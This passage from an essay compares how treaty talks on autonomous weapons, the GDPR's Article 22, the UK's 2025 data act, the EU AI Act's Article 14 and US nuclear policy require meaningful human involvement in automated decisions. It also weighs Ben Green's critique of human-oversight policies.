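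In 2023 the UN Secretary-General recommended that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026, according to UNODA's *What are LAWS?* The instrument would ban lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war, and regulate all others. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria had warned in September that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Brazil, Austria and five other states formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument.

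The proposal failed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The Convention works by consensus, so a single opponent can block a proposal. Türkiye had also said in September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. China was more cautious and asked for a mandate that all parties could accept.

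The parties agreed to two more years of expert work. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, A News reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

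Both descriptions are fair. The previous mandate was to formulate *elements* of an instrument, and the new one is to develop the instrument itself. But the disagreement about whether it should be binding is only postponed until 2028, when opponents can use the same veto. Until then, they can also threaten a veto to weaken the wording, as Austria thinks a few delegations did in September.

States that lose patience could negotiate outside the Convention, as groups of willing governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then adopt a strict default like Amoroso and Tamburrini's without the consent of states that oppose it. Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither of those treaties, and if they stayed out of a new one, a commander from any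 of them could still launch his munition over the valley under the existing rules.

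## Civilian laws that require human involvement

Outside war, legislators have required human involvement by statute since the 1970s, and courts and regulators enforce those statutes. In January 1978, France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for a decision that assessed somebody's behaviour (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The European Union adopted a broader version in 1995, which survives as Article 22 of its data protection regulation. Such laws help show whether a legal rule can demand more than a human's presence. It also matters whether they require effective control, whether they require tracking or tracing, and whether they give the person affected standing, meaning a right to be heard or to challenge the result.

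### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The standard example is software that refuses an online application for credit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health.

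So Article 22 doesn't require a human to make every important decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's public services, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Review can take a decision outside the rule, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated, or it can be something the organisation has to provide. Article 22 doesn't apply if a loan officer really decides, but if software decides under the contract exception, the bank must provide human review when the applicant asks for it.

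An organisation could try to get around a requirement for human involvement by having someone approve every automated decision. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection authorities, tried to prevent this in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision", as quoted in IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that the review should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person supplies.

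In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, also said that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

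On this reading, a person who presses a button by reflex does not count as human involvement under Article 22. The reviewer needs the authority to correct the decision, the competence to judge it, and enough information and time to assess it thoroughly. These conditions cover most of what effective control over a single decision requires, but an organisation has to meet them only if it wants to stay outside the article.

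### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

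The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer a loan. The judges reasoned that if calculating the score were only preparation, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation and the bank would generally be unable to give one. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

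The answer therefore depends on how much the score determines the outcome in practice, and the presence of a human at the bank doesn't settle it. But the judges took the facts about bank lending as given and did not examine how any loan officer worked, so the case leaves open how much human review would have been enough.

Frequent agreement with a system's recommendations is weak evidence that a human review is token. In the earlier comparison of three reviewers, the careful one overrode 68 recommendations and the random one 100, so a regulator who counted overrides would prefer the random reviewer. The ICO's 2019 test is better because it combines routine agreement with a failure to show any real assessment.

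The CJEU has since strengthened the right to an explanation. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the court required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer. An Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22, because the company's software had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts. Suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low customer ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL,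 describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disagrees and has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The fine makes it expensive to leave humans out. It is less useful for determining how good a reviewer has to be, because the regulator found that there was no reviewer.

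### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The main provisions came into force on 5 February 2026 and replaced Article 22 in the United Kingdom.

The Act also removed the general prohibition, so organisations may now leave significant decisions to software unless they use sensitive data or rely, as their legal basis, on a list of purposes that the law approves in advance. They must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that most people would lose the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful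 human involvement.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", beyond requiring people to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal traits. Ministers can specify which cases count through regulations approved by Parliament. The complaint that the phrase is too vague for a treaty has less force here, because a regulator, the courts and ministers can all clarify it. Ministers could also weaken the requirement by declaring that cursory review is meaningful.

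The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Somebody who approves every decision by reflex still has that opportunity, so those decisions don't count as entirely automated. Parliament evidently knew how to require only that a human be present, and it chose a more demanding phrase for everybody else.

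The ICO explains that phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that it updated on 31 March. The human should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
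- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The human should do this for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record. Spot checks aren't enough because some people's cases would not be reviewed. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and the human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful involvement.

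Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, since designers finish their work long before anyone decides about a particular person. The statute concerns involvement *in taking a decision* about somebody, which is narrower than control of a system. This explains the apparent conflict with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for whom road planners may keep control of driverless vehicles that nobody steers. Responsibility may still trace back to a designer.

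The draft requires the understanding that forms half of the tracing condition, but not the other half, that the same person knows they must answer for the result. Data protection law mostly assigns responsibility to organisations. In October 2026 the ICO warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). A company can therefore be liable even if no single employee both understood the system and felt answerable for it.

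The guidance was still a draft in the summer of 2026, when the law firm Edwin Coe wrote in *AI and recruitment* that it expected a final version later that year. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says that a code that courts must take into account will follow, but not before 2027.

Many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to an ICO report summarised by Keystone Law (2026). The ICO based the report on conversations with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. That is a small sample, but if employers can't tell whether their own staff are meaningfully involved, a rejected candidate will find it much harder to tell.

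Under both the GDPR and the British Act, the special rights to be heard and to contest a decision apply only when there is no meaningful human involvement. A candidate rejected by software can demand that a human look again, but a candidate rejected by an attentive manager on the software's advice has no such right under these provisions, although other laws may help. Legislators have treated human involvement as a substitute for the right to challenge a decision. That would be reasonable if attentive people caught nearly every error, but the careful reviewer in the earlier example missed 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations.

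### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 takes a different approach. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and its duties fall first on the companies that supply them. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

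- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

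Of the civilian laws discussed here, this comes closest to requiring effective control. The overseer needs information, skill and a means of correction, and the stop button is a causal channel. The list omits time, although a system that gave nobody time to react could hardly count as one people can oversee effectively. The duty on automation bias is weak, because the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions might have done so even if reminded of the danger.

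Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This takes the interests of affected people into account, much as the inclusion claim would. But the article relies on the overseer to respond to those interests, and doesn't require evidence that the system and its overseer do so reliably. It also doesn't require the overseer to understand their own responsibility. Article 14 gives affected people no role, though elsewhere in the Act, people can complain to an authority, and those significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation.

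Courts cannot yet show how demanding Article 14 is in practice, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed it until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 would not directly govern either of the invented cases. The Act excludes military systems such as the loitering munition, and the self-driving car falls under separate rules on vehicle approval, whose drafters will have to take requirements like those of Article 14 into account.

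### Nuclear weapons

The American provision on nuclear weapons is military, but it belongs here because few statutes mention human action and weapons together. In the annual defence authorisation act of December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

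This is a statement of policy that uses "should" instead of "shall" and carries no penalty. It requires a human act, as Article 36 did in 2013 for every attack, but does not specify what that human must know. It also concerns how people carry out the President's decision more than how the President reaches it. If the President ordered a launch because a faulty AI system reported incoming missiles, officers could carry out the order by hand and comply fully with the principle. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contained a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the President's decisions as well as executing them, but an administration can replace a posture review.

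A 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have gone further by denying federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system that was not under "meaningful human control". The bill defined the term as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use.

The four laws compare as follows:

| | Effective control? | Tracking or tracing? | Standing for the affected person? |
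|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Partly. A reviewer must be able to change the decision if the organisation wants to avoid the prohibition | Little of either. Where a national law authorises automated decisions, it must guard against errors and discrimination | Yes, if the decision is solely automated |
| UK Act of 2025 | Partly, as in the GDPR, but without a general prohibition | The regulator's draft requires the reviewer to understand the system, which is half of tracing | Yes, if the decision is solely automated |
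| AI Act, Article 14 | Mostly, once it applies | Half of tracing. Tracking only as an aim of oversight | Not in Article 14, but elsewhere in the Act |
| US nuclear policy | No. It requires only a human act | Neither | No |

### Green's objection

The law can therefore require more than a human's presence, at least on paper. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that such policies have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, because they can't reliably tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice. Second, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can justify adopting a dubious system by saying that a human will correct it, then blame the human when that fails.

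A criminal case from Wisconsin illustrates this worry. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company that made it kept the formula secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and ruled that the score must not determine the sentence. Protection for defendants therefore depended largely on whether judges could properly weigh a score they couldn't check.

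The experiments on automation bias support Green's first point, though they show people to be poor overseers rather than useless ones. His second point depends on what the agency would have done without the oversight policy. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, a reviewer who catches some errors is better than none. If it could only defend the algorithm by pointing to the reviewer, as the Wisconsin court seems to have done, requiring oversight may have allowed a bad system to be used. This will vary from case to case, so Green's argument is more a reason to distrust oversight as a justification for an algorithm than a reason to abolish oversight.

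One reply is to place duties on designers, as Article 14 does. Reviewers can override a system only if the supplier has built in a way to do so. But the organisation that uses the system determines how many cases a reviewer must handle in an hour and whether the manager resents delays. If reviewers have only four seconds to look at a display, designing it well won't help them.

Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then have to review and approve this justification. Even a small trial could expose most overseers who reject recommendations at random. If a tester planted 20 wrong recommendations among real ones, someone who rejects one in ten at random would catch five or more of them only about 4 per cent of the time.

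Reviewers who know they are being tested in a trial before deployment will be unusually alert, and their attention may fade later, so agencies would need to keep planting errors after the system was in use. None of the four laws expressly requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, which is surprising because all but the American law depend on those reviewers.

Rights to contest a decision help in a different way, because they involve someone who has both information and a motive. An Uber driver wrongly suspected of fraud knows where she drove that day, and will put more effort into her case than a reviewer with hundreds of others. But she has to know that software made the decision, and she may wait a long time for a result. The French drivers first complained in 2020 about a practice dating back to 2018, and the fine came in 2026. Complaints also reveal only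 the errors that hurt the person complaining, since nobody contests a loan they should not have received. And if the complaint goes to another employee who approves whatever the software suggests, the driver gains very little.

Contesting a decision is also most useful when somebody can still reverse it. Uber can reactivate an account and a bank can reconsider a loan, and either could compensate the person for what they lost in the meantime. The shepherd in the valley cannot contest the munition's dive, so any protection for him has to work before the dive begins.
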